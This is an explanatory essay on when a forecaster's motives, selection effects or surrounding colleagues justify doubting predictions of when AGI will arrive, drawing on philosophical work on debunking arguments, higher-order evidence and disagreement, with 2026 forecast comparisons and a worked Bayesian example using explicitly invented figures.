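# Bias arguments in AI forecasting: when the causes of an expert's confidence are a reason to doubt it

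## What is a bias argument about an AI forecast?

A bias argument is an argument that a forecast deserves less trust because something other than the evidence produced it. Critics often make this argument about predictions of when advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will arrive or how dangerous it will be. They trace a prediction to the forecaster's salary, fears or hopes, or to a circle of friends who all believe the same thing. A bias argument can be a good reason for doubt, but it can also be a way to dismiss a forecast without reading it. People on every side of the debate about AI use bias arguments.

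Suppose the head of an AI laboratory gives artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and a 95% chance by the end of 2030. AGI here means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, though definitions differ a good deal. A critic replies that the laboratory needs to raise billions and that early dates attract investors. Now suppose a professor who has argued for thirty years that current methods cannot produce general intelligence expects AGI no earlier than 2070. Another critic replies that the professor is protecting a life's work. Both critics have explained why the forecasters make their predictions, but neither has mentioned any fact about AI.

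Critics could just as easily accuse either forecaster of the opposite bias. The laboratory head has a reason to name a later date than she believes, because alarming dates can lead to regulation, and the professor's department may win more grants when AGI seems near. Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* points out that one can think of biases that would push people to either side of any issue. In the essay's example, decades of science fiction and lobbying by contractors could bias people in favour of moon colonies, while dislike of technology or impatience with distant payoffs could bias them against. The essay adds that some supposed biases merely rename the opinion they are meant to explain. A critic who attributes support for regulating technology companies to "anti-tech populism" may be saying only that the supporters want regulation. "AI hype" and "doomerism" can do the same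 when a critic has no separate evidence for them.

### Object level and meta level

The laboratory head's prediction is what forecasters call a timeline, a forecast of when AI will reach a stated capability, usually given as a range of dates with probabilities. People can dispute a timeline on two levels. The object level is the question itself and the evidence on it, such as measured trends in what AI systems can do. The meta level consists of facts about the people and processes that produced an opinion, such as their motives, training and past accuracy.

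A dispute from November 2026 is almost entirely about the forecasts themselves rather than the causes of the forecasters' confidence. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long a person would need for the same work. Several well-known forecasts of very fast progress extend METR's trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares these forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in those companies' own work. He concludes that the forecasts greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can handle, but he calls the forecasters honest and competent. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* similarly examines a forecast by the AI company Anthropic. It restates the prediction precisely enough for events to prove it false, works out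 what would have to happen along the way, and explains why its author finds the prediction unlikely.

PC Gamer's *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing* includes a meta-level reply. The magazine reported that 73% of AI experts thought AI would be good for jobs, compared with 23% of American adults, and remarked that the experts "would say that, wouldn't they?" This remark is about the experts and doesn't address whether AI will be good for jobs.

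### The argument in two lines

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, reduces the reasoning to a premise and a conclusion. In slightly simplified words:

- **Bias premise:** this person is biased on this question.
- **Debunking conclusion:** we have reason to give this person's report on it less weight.

Debunking, in this sense, means lowering the weight given to a belief or report by explaining its causes, without examining the case for it. Ballantyne sketches one way to argue from bias to doubt. Evidence that a thinker is biased is evidence that the thinker is unreliable, which makes it rational to lower one's confidence in what the thinker reports. He considers this inference the easy part. It is harder to find a good reason to believe that the thinker is biased, and he compares several strategies for doing so.

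The premise is also weaker than it sounds. Ballantyne treats bias as a disposition to form inaccurate or unreasonable views on some matter in some situation. A biased person runs a real risk of error, but the laboratory head may want investors' money, lean towards early dates because of it, and still be right about 2028. A forecaster can also be unreliable without being biased. If the professor relies on three-year-old test results, his forecast may be poor for reasons unrelated to his life's work. The conclusion is limited too, since a reason to reduce confidence in a report somewhat is much weaker than a reason to ignore it.

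### Distorted judgment, misreporting and selection

Critics use the word "bias" for at least three different causes.

One kind of bias is distorted judgment. The laboratory head sincerely believes her 2028 forecast and would give the same date in private, but she believes it partly because she wants it to be true or because everyone around her believes it.

Another is deliberate misreporting. In this case, the laboratory head privately expects AGI in 2035 but says 2028 to please investors. She may have formed her private view well, and if so she is not biased on Ballantyne's definition, which concerns how people form their views. A listener still has good reason to discount what she says, but would need a different kind of evidence to establish misreporting, namely a gap between her public and private statements, or between her statements and her plans.

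The remaining cause is selection, a process that decides whose opinion reaches the listener. In a footnote, Ballantyne gives the example of a juror who knows that an attorney will look for experts favourable to her side. The juror may discount an expert's testimony for that reason without suspecting the expert of psychological bias. PC Gamer's joke relies partly on the same idea. The experts in question came from a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, which counted people in the United States as experts if their work related to AI and they had written for or presented at an AI conference in 2023 or 2024. People who think little of AI's prospects seldom build a career in it, so the average answer in such a group could lean towards optimism even if every member answered honestly and reasoned well.

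Selection is hard to correct for because it can shift a survey's results in more than one direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent those optimistic about what the field can achieve. The research group AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues for its latest round and analysed 1,580 replies. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results, the survey team thinks that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less at these venues. If company researchers expect AGI sooner than academics do, under-representing them makes the survey's dates later, while over-representing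 optimists makes the dates earlier, and nobody has shown which effect is larger.

### The person's word, the argument and the truth

It matters just as much what a critic thinks the bias discredits. A forecaster who speaks in public gives listeners her word that a claim is true, and often an argument for it. The critic may doubt her word, her argument, or the claim itself.

Suppose the laboratory head supports her dates with a published chart of AI performance over six years and a calculation that extends the curve to 2028, and the critic then shows that she needs the money. A listener who would have moved towards 2028 merely because a well-informed person said so should now move less. But her finances don't affect whether the data are accurate or whether the curve justifies the extension, and anyone can check both. Her motives don't affect when AGI will arrive, either. If the listener disregards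 her word completely, he returns to what he believed before she spoke, with no new reason to think that AGI is far away. Similarly, proof that the professor is defending his life's work weakens the authority of his 2070 forecast but doesn't support 2028.

An argument is harder to separate from the speaker when it depends on the speaker's word. On November 5, 2026, METR published a report on Anthropic after four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. They concluded that AI development there was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, and that some critics already doubted METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Readers cannot inspect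 the missing data, so they have to trust METR's judgment and Anthropic's choice of what to release. A doubt about either weakens the published argument, but it does not show that progress at Anthropic has failed to speed up. The laboratory head's chart is open to a similar doubt if she picked it from ten charts and did not show the other nine.

### Direction and confidence

A forecast can have the wrong date or too much certainty. The laboratory head's central estimate is the end of 2028, by which she gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving. She is confident enough to put the chance at 95% by the end of 2030. A listener might accept her central estimate but think that nobody could know enough to justify the 95%. He could lower that figure to 70%, which would raise the chance that AGI comes after 2030 or never from 5% to 30%. A motive such as fundraising suggests that her dates are too early. Colleagues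 who never disagree with her may have made her much more certain without changing her central estimate. A critic who says only that she is "biased" has not told us which figure to change, or in which direction.

Forecasters can be overconfident without their dates being too early, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, may be an example. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's dates had become only slightly earlier, but that better modelling and evidence had left the group "somewhat more confident". Three months later, largely because of METR's report, the dates became much earlier. Eli Lifland's central estimate for an AI able to replace a company's human researchers went from about 2030 to 2027. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz,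 notes that Daniel Kokotajlo, the most inclined of the group to early dates, had given only about a 4% chance to the acceleration that has since appeared. If METR is right, critics who thought the group's August dates were too early were wrong about the direction of the error, but those who thought its members were too sure of themselves may have been right. One surprise is weak evidence of overconfidence, though, because events with a 4% chance do happen, and METR itself would not be surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

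### Why AI forecasts attract bias arguments

People can settle a short-range forecast by waiting. In a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel on AI, asked how long a software task AI would complete with 80% success on METR's test by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the best result at the time was 1.5 hours and that typical answers were between 3 and 4 hours. On May 8, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Nobody can check the professor's forecast of 2070 this way yet, so anyone who wants to judge it today must either work through the evidence or judge the professor.

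Most people do not have time to work through the evidence. Ballantyne observes that we can neither accept everything we hear nor fact-check all of it, and that judging someone biased lets us move on quickly. In AI, grounds for alleging bias are always available because so many of the people who know the subject have a stake in it. Company staff profit from excitement about their products, academics have positions to defend, and many who study the dangers work for organisations founded to reduce them. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts from five kinds of expert and finds that the groups have different weaknesses and that no forecast seems especially reliable.

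The experts also disagree widely. The table compares the AI Impacts survey with the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of April and May 2026. The survey's results appeared in September 2026, but its answers date from December 2024. The panel includes superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. A small poll of 103 researchers, taken by the news site Cybernews in October 2026, comes from a Romanian press report, Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The most recent forecasts are from the AI Futures Project, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), and from Mowshowitz, who was responding to them.

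| Source | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio, on the AI Impacts survey | High-level machine intelligence: AI can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2042 |
| Portfolio, on the AI Impacts survey | Full automation of labor: for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2098 |
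| Forecasting Research Institute | AGI: most of the panel agrees that a commercial system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor | 80% before 2100; if it happens, median year 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters |
| Playtech, on the Cybernews poll | AGI: a system performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training | 22.3% say it exists, 24.3% expect it within two years, 3.9% say never |
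| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher, as above | Under 50% in 2027, "but not so far under" |

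Part of this spread comes from differences in the questions. A researcher could consistently tell Cybernews that AGI exists and tell the Forecasting Research Institute to expect it in 2050, because the institute sets a much higher bar for AGI. In the AI Impacts survey, the date for machines that outdo people at every task is 56 years from the date for machines that outdo people at every occupation, and the survey team cannot fully explain why. The institute's 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the experts give an 80% chance. Multiplying that 80% by the even chance that AGI would then arrive by 2050 gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by that year.

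Definitions do not explain the whole gap between the forecasts, however. The institute's idea of AGI is close to the automation of all white-collar work, which the AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance of happening before 2028. The institute's median expert gives AGI a 25% chance by 2039, even assuming that it comes before 2100. The institute's panel answered half a year before METR's report, which may explain some of the gap, but the panel's earlier answers already showed one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of those forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI laboratories were warning of.

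A disagreement this large between two informed groups suggests that something has distorted the judgment of one of them, but it does not show which one. Across all the panel's questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute roughly half of the variation in expert forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to the uncertainty that each expert expressed. A claim that one group's forecasts are biased early or late can explain only the differences between experts.

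## Can the cause of a belief count against it?

Critics have explained where the laboratory head's and the professor's forecasts came from, but a common response is that such explanations prove nothing. Logic textbooks warn against the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. Suppose the laboratory head first thought of 2028 while reading a science fiction novel, and later collected six years of data that pointed to the same year. The data support that date as well as they would if she had never read the novel. Jong and Visala, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered*, describe the fallacy as confusing the context of discovery (how somebody arrived at an idea) with the context of justification (what supports it).

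### Lewis on explaining opponents away

C. S. Lewis made the best-known case against judging a belief by its cause in a 1940s essay quoted by Futility Closet (2023). He imagines a man who has done his accounts and believes he has a large balance at the bank. A doubter who suspects wishful thinking can't settle the matter by studying the man's wishes. The only way to find out, Lewis writes, is to "sit down and work through the sum yourself". If the sum is wrong, the doubter can then ask why the man got it wrong.

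Lewis thought his contemporaries had reversed this order. They assumed without discussion that an opponent was wrong and then explained how he had become so silly. Lewis called this vice "Bulverism", after its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. In a passage that Worldview Bulletin reprints, Bulver discovers the method at the age of five, when he hears his father argue, correctly, that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man," which has no bearing on whether the claim is true.

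Lewis showed that nobody can explain an error before establishing that there is one. A critic who says that the professor clings to his forecast of 2070 because of his life's work has already assumed that the forecast is wrong. If AGI does arrive in 2070, the professor may have read the evidence well.

The critic's own beliefs have causes too. A reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes a later passage in which Lewis treats a reason as a special kind of cause. He complains that Bulverists credit themselves with reasons and their opponents with mere causes. Roger White's *You just believe that because* (2010) gives an example of a cause that is also a reason. White believes that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both explains and justifies his belief, so finding a belief's cause is not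 enough to discredit it.

But Lewis's remedy only works for someone who has the figures and can add them up. He also goes too far in suggesting that the man's state of mind can never matter. Suppose the man did his accounts at three in the morning after drinking a bottle of whisky. A banker who hears this has good reason not to lend on the basis of those accounts, even before checking them. The banker has learned that the man's word is a poor guide to his balance, though not that the balance is small.

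### What a debunking argument needs

The philosopher Guy Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, examined a form of argument that avoids the genetic fallacy. His subject was the claim that some moral beliefs are unjustified because evolution gave them to us, but he notes that people use the same form of argument on many other subjects. In simplified words, it runs:

- **Causal premise:** a certain process explains why this person believes the claim.
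- **Epistemic premise:** the process is "off-track", meaning that it does not track the truth about the claim.
- **Conclusion:** the person's belief is unjustified.

A process tracks the truth when the beliefs it produces depend on the facts. A working thermometer tracks the temperature of a room, but one stuck at 20 degrees does not, even though its reading is correct whenever the room happens to be at 20. The epistemic premise links the origin of a belief to how well it is supported, and Bulver's mother did not supply such a link.

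The conclusion concerns whether the belief is justified, not whether it is true. Similarly, the laboratory head's need for money is a reason to trust her word less, but it doesn't make a later date more likely. Philosophers say that an argument undercuts a claim when it removes the claim's support, and rebuts it when it gives evidence that the claim is false. To rebut a belief by explaining it, a critic would need to show that it came from a process that leads people away from the truth, like a thermometer that always reads ten degrees too high. A forecaster whose dates had always proved too early might be an example.

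Critics of AI forecasts often fail to establish either premise. The laboratory head's need for investors gives her a motive, but the causal premise says that this motive explains her belief. The motive probably does not explain it if she already expected AGI by 2028 as a graduate student with nothing to sell. The epistemic premise also needs an argument, because a founder who may lose her company if her date is wrong could be more careful. Beliefs often have several causes. If good data and the need for money both pushed her towards 2028, the critic has shown only that her belief has less support than she thinks.

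### The pilot who may be short of oxygen

Most philosophers who think that a belief's cause can count against it begin with doubts about one's own reasoning. Adam Elga's 2008 conference paper *Lucky to be rational* describes a pilot who has done some tricky calculations and is confident that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Then she notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs judgment. Hypoxia can be impossible to detect in oneself, and Elga quotes a warning in a pilots' magazine that a hypoxic pilot may feel more confident and relaxed than normal. The pilot therefore cannot reassure herself by observing that her reasoning seems clear.

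Elga concludes that she should become much less confident in her calculation, even if the altitude has not affected her and every step is correct.

The pilot's altitude is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well someone has judged the evidence, not about the question itself. It has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* uses a version of this example as its standard case.

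David Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, illustrates how odd such evidence is with an example about a drug. A volunteer in an experiment sips some coffee and is given a practice puzzle: if all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, what follows? He correctly answers that Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then tell him that the coffee contained a drug that makes 80% of people almost always fail such puzzles without noticing anything wrong. His answer still necessarily follows from the premises, whatever the coffee contained, yet Christensen thinks he should lose much of his confidence. It would seem unreasonable, for example, for him to bet heavily on his answer. If he had instead worked out a dose for a critically ill patient, he ought to have someone check it before writing the prescription.

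Christensen describes a juror who is convinced that a man called Jocko committed a murder, partly because a video appears to show Jocko bragging about it. In a case of ordinary undercutting, the juror learns that Jocko has an identical twin who shares the characteristics that tied Jocko to the crime, which weakens the evidence against Jocko for everybody. If the juror learns instead that someone has drugged him, the evidence is as strong as before, but he can no longer trust his grasp of it. He has to partly set aside his reasons, which Christensen calls bracketing them, while a clear-headed juror with the same evidence does not.

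This difference helps to reconcile Lewis with Elga. An air traffic controller who has the pilot's figures can do the calculation on the ground and trust the result, however little oxygen the pilot has. A passenger who cannot do the calculation, and who believes there is enough fuel only because the pilot said so, should worry along with her. Lewis's advice to work through the sum therefore helps only the controller. Someone who hears that AGI will arrive by 2028 may be in either position, depending on whether he can assess the case for the date or has only the forecaster's word.

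This kind of caution has a drawback, which Christensen shows with another example. On Sunday, a scientist can say that if tomorrow's experiment gives a certain result, her hypothesis is very probably true. She can say this even if she supposes that someone will slip a reason-distorting drug into her coffee on Monday morning, because the drug doesn't affect the link between the result and the hypothesis. But if she gets the result on Monday and also learns about the drug, she should not be confident in the hypothesis. So she can foresee on Sunday that justified caution may lead her to underrate a theory that is probably true.

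Not everyone accepts that higher-order evidence should change what people believe about the world. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that a person with good reasons for a belief may keep it and consider himself lucky that his upbringing led him to it. Katia Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, objects that this would allow people to ignore even the strongest evidence of error. If a woman learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine, she should doubt it, just as she should if an atlas named Augusta as the capital. *More hope for conciliationism* treats the general question as unsettled. Vavova's example is hard to reject, though, and anyone who denies that such evidence matters would also have to tell the pilot to fly on to Hawaii without reconsidering.

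### The father at the music contest

The pilot can't show that her brain is working well by arguing that there is enough fuel and that she correctly concluded so. Her claim that there is enough fuel rests on the calculation that is in doubt.

Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, proposes a rule against the same mistake in judging other people. Under his independence requirement, people must not use their own reasoning about a question to decide how far to trust someone else's opinion on it. Without such a rule, an amateur could dismiss any number of experts on the grounds that he is right and they disagree with him.

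Ballantyne takes an example of proper discounting from Christensen. A listener at a contest for high-school musicians becomes convinced that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man in the next seat says the opposite, and then she learns that he is Aksel's father. She may discount his opinion because parents seldom judge their own children impartially, which she could have known without hearing either of them play, but not on the grounds that Kirsten was clearly better and he must therefore be biased.

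Ballantyne adds that the father might judge such contests professionally and be specially trained to avoid bias towards his own students. In that case, being Aksel's father would no longer be enough to show that he is biased.

Critics of AI forecasts break the independence requirement when they infer the bias from the forecast. Someone who finds 2028 absurd as a date for AGI may reason that no honest expert could believe it, so the laboratory head must have a commercial motive. Likewise, a critic who finds 2070 absurd may decide that only wounded pride could explain the professor's date. Both accusations depend entirely on the critic's own opinion about AGI. If a critic instead had evidence that founders who are raising money tend to announce dates that prove too early, he could point this out without having any view about when AGI will come.

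### Does the requirement waste good evidence?

The philosopher Thomas Kelly objects that the independence requirement makes people ignore evidence they have. Christensen reports Kelly's example of two people, Right and Wrong, who regard each other as equally reliable and have the same evidence about some claim. The evidence supports a probability of 20%. Right judges it correctly and says 20%, while Wrong misjudges it and says 80%. If neither may use the evidence to assess the other, and they give both opinions equal weight, they will both move to 50%. Kelly finds it implausible that Right should have to move as far as Wrong to be rational.

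In a companion example, one person says 70% and the other says 90%, while the evidence still supports 20%. They settle on 80%, and it would be strange to call that reasonable merely because they compromised.

Christensen replies that the requirement covers only one piece of evidence, the fact that somebody else disagrees. People can respond correctly to that fact and still hold an unreasonable belief because they misjudged the rest of the evidence. The original evidence, which Wrong misread, therefore gives him a further reason to change his mind. Right did not misread it, and although her colleague's opinion has misled her, following misleading evidence is not a failure of reasoning.

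The reply answers the charge that the original evidence no longer matters, but Right still ends up further from the truth than she began. Some philosophers would let her rely on her own reasoning at least a little when she judges Wrong's opinion. Christensen points out in his earlier paper that even they can accept that she should discount that reasoning to some extent. His opponents also usually agree with him in simple cases. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Hardly anyone thinks the first friend may stay confident merely because her own sum came to $43.

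Brauer, in *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning*, observes that "the reasoning behind your initial belief" could mean one particular run through an argument or every run through an argument of that type. If it means the particular run, a person can set that run aside and still go through the argument again. The pilot could descend, breathe normally for a while and recalculate the fuel. Her new answer would be more trustworthy than her old one even if she used the same method.

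### Upbringing and company

Most influences on belief are less dramatic than hypoxia. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, essentially on a whim. He later noticed that Oxford graduates of his generation tended to accept the distinction between analytic statements, which are true by meaning alone, and synthetic ones, whose truth depends on how the world is. Harvard graduates knew the same arguments but tended to reject the distinction. Cohen found it disturbing that he might accept it because he had gone to Oxford.

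Vavova calls such a factor an irrelevant influence, meaning something that has affected a belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. She argues that discovering one is not enough by itself to cast doubt on a belief, and uses an imaginary experiment to explain what else is needed. The subjects watch a short video and then read some data about pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients. One subject finds the data so convincing that she goes home with a puppy for her grandmother. An email then tells her that, for half of the subjects, the video contained hidden cues that primed them to find the data convincing, and that the experimenters cannot disclose which half she was in.

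The subject now has a 50% chance of having misread the data. She cannot dismiss the email by saying that pet therapy works and so she must be in the half that read the data correctly. The experimenter could also have been primed, but she has no particular reason to think so. Vavova concludes that the mere possibility of error is no reason to revise a belief. A person should revise it to the extent that she has good independent reason to think she is mistaken, insofar as she can. The qualification "insofar as she can" matters because she may know that something has distorted her judgment without knowing in which direction.

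Cohen's position depends on the details. Vavova imagines that Harvard and Oxford each hire one of two cooks, one of whom sprinkles the food with drugs that cause fixed false beliefs. If Cohen doesn't know which cook went to Oxford, he is as badly off as the owner of the puppy. If instead the leading philosopher at Harvard was charismatic and his counterpart at Oxford was dull, Cohen could reasonably think that the error was more likely to lie at Harvard, because students tend to be won over by charismatic teachers. He wouldn't need any argument about analytic statements to reach that conclusion.

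In real life, Cohen thought that the two universities trained philosophers equally well. Vavova argues that this gives him a reason to worry if the dispute has a correct answer, because one of two equally good schools has then misled its students, and it could be his. According to Vavova, White thinks that if the discovery gives Cohen any reason for doubt, it is only because other competent people disagree with him, and Oxford's influence on his belief adds nothing. She replies that people brainwashed by a dictator have reason to distrust their beliefs even if nobody disagrees with them.

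According to Elga, whether Cohen should lose confidence depends on how the university influenced him. If both universities taught the same standards of reasoning but students trusted their local experts too much, Cohen has probably broken his own standards and should be less confident. If each university taught different standards and its students applied them perfectly, Elga sees no special reason for doubt, though the thought may be unsettling. Vavova's argument from two equally good schools would still give Cohen a reason to worry in that case.

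Her argument seems the better guide for forecasters. AGI on a stated definition will either arrive by 2028 or not, whereas the dispute over the distinction that troubled Cohen may have no correct answer. If one office extends trends, another studies how slowly past technologies spread, and their forecasts conflict, at least one forecast must be poor, even if both offices follow their own standards perfectly.

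### Would a general rule undermine every belief?

A belief can be reasonable even if something irrelevant to its truth helped to cause it. If people gave up every belief with such a cause, they would lose nearly all their beliefs. A woman who learned at school that the earth circles the sun would probably have believed that the sun circles the earth if she had been born in 1200. Her date of birth has no bearing on astronomy, but it would be absurd for her to stop believing that the earth moves.

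The rule also counts against belief in the rule itself. The blog Philosophy, et cetera (2015) considers a principle that discredits beliefs whose causes do not track the truth, and applies it to belief in that principle. An abstract philosophical claim has no effects in the world, so its truth can hardly have caused anybody to accept it. By the principle's own standard, then, nobody should believe it. The principle could still be true, since there could be truths that nobody can justify. But anyone who used it to discredit other people's beliefs would have to explain why belief in the principle is exempt.

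Using a sweeping argument selectively causes a similar difficulty. Kahane points out that some philosophers use evolution to discredit only certain moral beliefs, while others use a parallel argument against moral beliefs in general. These uses are incompatible, because someone who wants to keep some moral beliefs cannot accept an argument that discredits them all. A critic who says that people expect AGI soon only because their friends do faces much the same problem. His own friends influence him too, and he needs to explain why their influence doesn't discredit his views.

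A milder rule would require people to lower their confidence whenever they have no independent reason to think themselves reliable. White rejects such requirements because they lead to general scepticism. People would have to use evidence from their senses to show that those senses are reliable, and every other test would eventually have the same problem. He concludes that people must sometimes trust their own reasoning without independent proof.

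Vavova thinks that this concedes too much. Under her principle, people should change their minds when they have good independent reason to think that they are *un*reliable, but they don't have to prove that they are reliable. The pilot's altitude gives her such a reason, while the fact that everybody had some kind of childhood doesn't give anyone one. Anyone who wants to discredit a belief therefore has to supply the reason for expecting error.

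### A researcher whose colleagues agree with her

Suppose an engineer at the laboratory also expects AGI by the end of 2028. She asks twenty colleagues when they expect it, and nearly all agree with her. Should this make her doubt her forecast?

Her colleagues' agreement could reassure her. Christensen notes that if he has worked out a sum and a reliable friend gets the same answer, he should become more confident. If the twenty colleagues each studied the data separately, they have checked her work. But if they all took their date from one admired chief scientist, they are only repeating one person's opinion. The laboratory may also prefer to hire people who already expect AGI soon. In that case, their agreement adds little support, but it also doesn't show that the workplace caused her belief.

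She has more reason to worry if she has been accepting weak arguments because the people around her like them. Elga warns that people may be less able to catch errors in reasoning that their "intellectual buddies" endorse. Suppose she expected AGI in 2040 before she joined the laboratory, moved to 2028 within six months, and can't name any result that changed her mind. She also remembers complaining when an outsider based a late date on a single chart, although her colleagues' early date also rests on one. She could discover all this without deciding when AGI will arrive, so it gives her good independent reason to think she has broken her own standards. Since her date moved earlier, the error has probably made it too early.

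The same change of mind would be no reason to doubt her belief if she had spent those six months testing unreleased models that performed far better than she expected. Her workplace would still have caused the belief, but by giving her relevant evidence. This is more like the memory of the baby's name than the stuck thermometer.

Suppose she meets researchers at another institute who have seen equally good evidence and nearly all say 2050. If she thought them as competent as her colleagues until she heard their date, she is in Cohen's position. She may not restore her confidence by arguing that they must be out of touch because they say 2050 and AGI is coming in 2028. She may restore it if she finds, say, that they had not seen last year's models. Otherwise she should become less certain of 2028, though she need not adopt 2050. Like the pilot, she could also repeat her reasoning under better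 conditions, by writing out the case for her date and having someone outside the laboratory look for mistakes.

The professor should ask the same questions if everyone in his department expects AGI no earlier than 2070. Perhaps his colleagues have each examined current methods and found the same flaw, or he stopped reading papers the department laughs at. If he cannot remember when he last checked one of those papers, he has a reason to be less sure of the forecast, even though it may be correct.

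## How far should a bias argument move a reader?

If the professor has a reason to be less sure of his 2070 forecast, so does anyone who took his word for it. To work out how much less sure, a reader can treat a forecast as testimony and ask how likely the forecaster was to give it. The number she needs is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the statement is if it is true than if it is false. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then gives:

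new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25.

### One expert, with and without a motive

Suppose a reader gives "AGI before 2030" a 20% chance, and an expert then tells her that it will happen. He would say so with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. (All the figures about this reader and her experts are made up.) The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4, so her odds rise from 0.25 to 1 and her probability from 20% to 50%.

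She then learns that the expert's company is raising money and that early dates please investors. She estimates that someone in his position would say "before 2030" with probability 0.95 if that is true and 0.6 if it is false. The ratio is now about 1.58, so she should move from 20% to about 28% instead of 50%.

The motive weakens his claim as evidence only by making him more likely to make it when it is false. If the motive had raised only his chance of making the claim when it is true, from 0.8 to 0.95, she would have reached 54% after hearing him. If it had also raised his chance of making the claim when it is false from 0.2 to 0.3, instead of to 0.6, she would have reached 44%. If it had raised that chance to 0.8, she would have reached 23%. A critic who shows only that the expert is eager to announce AGI has therefore not shown how far to discount him. The critic also needs some measurement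 of how often people with his motive announce things that turn out to be false.

The reader may also be unsure whether the motive affects the expert at all. If she thinks there is an even chance that it does, she averages the two sets of probabilities, which gives 0.875 and 0.4, and moves to about 35%. Medical statisticians face the same uncertainty when they combine studies. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* (2025) describes a method that gives each study a probability of being biased and treats its result as a mixture of the biased and unbiased cases.

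| The expert | Chance he says "before 2030" if true | Chance he says it if false | Reader's probability after "before 2030" | Reader's probability after "not before 2030" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no motive | 0.8 | 0.2 | 50% | 6% |
| Has a motive | 0.95 | 0.6 | 28% | 3% |
| Has an even chance of a motive | 0.875 | 0.4 | 35% | 5% |
| Says "before 2030" regardless | 1 | 1 | 20% | He never says this |

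The 35% is lower than 39%, the midpoint between 28% and 50%, because the expert's statement is itself evidence that the motive affects him. The reader thinks a motivated expert would say "before 2030" 67% of the time and an unmotivated one 32% of the time, so his statement raises her estimate of the chance that the motive affects him from 50% to 68%. Part of that rise comes from her own doubts about AGI. If she had started with a 50% chance of AGI before 2030, her estimate would have risen only to 61%.

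The philosopher Erik Olsson and his co-authors have studied this practice of judging a source's reliability by what it says. The practice conflicts with Christensen's independence requirement, because the reader's own doubts about AGI affect how far she trusts the expert. To meet the requirement, a reader could leave the chance of a motive at 50% and settle on 39%. With these figures, the choice changes her answer by only about 4 percentage points.

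### Discounting leads back to the earlier view

However strong the expert's motive for saying "before 2030" is, it gives the reader no reason to lower her probability of AGI by then below the 20% she started with. A stronger motive brings the likelihood ratio of his statement closer to 1, and at 1 the statement has no effect, so she stays at 20%.

*Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2013) uses this reasoning to model ad hominem arguments, which attack a speaker instead of what the speaker said. In the model, a wholly unreliable source is as likely to argue for a claim when it is false as when it is true, so the source's argument should not change a reader's confidence in the claim.

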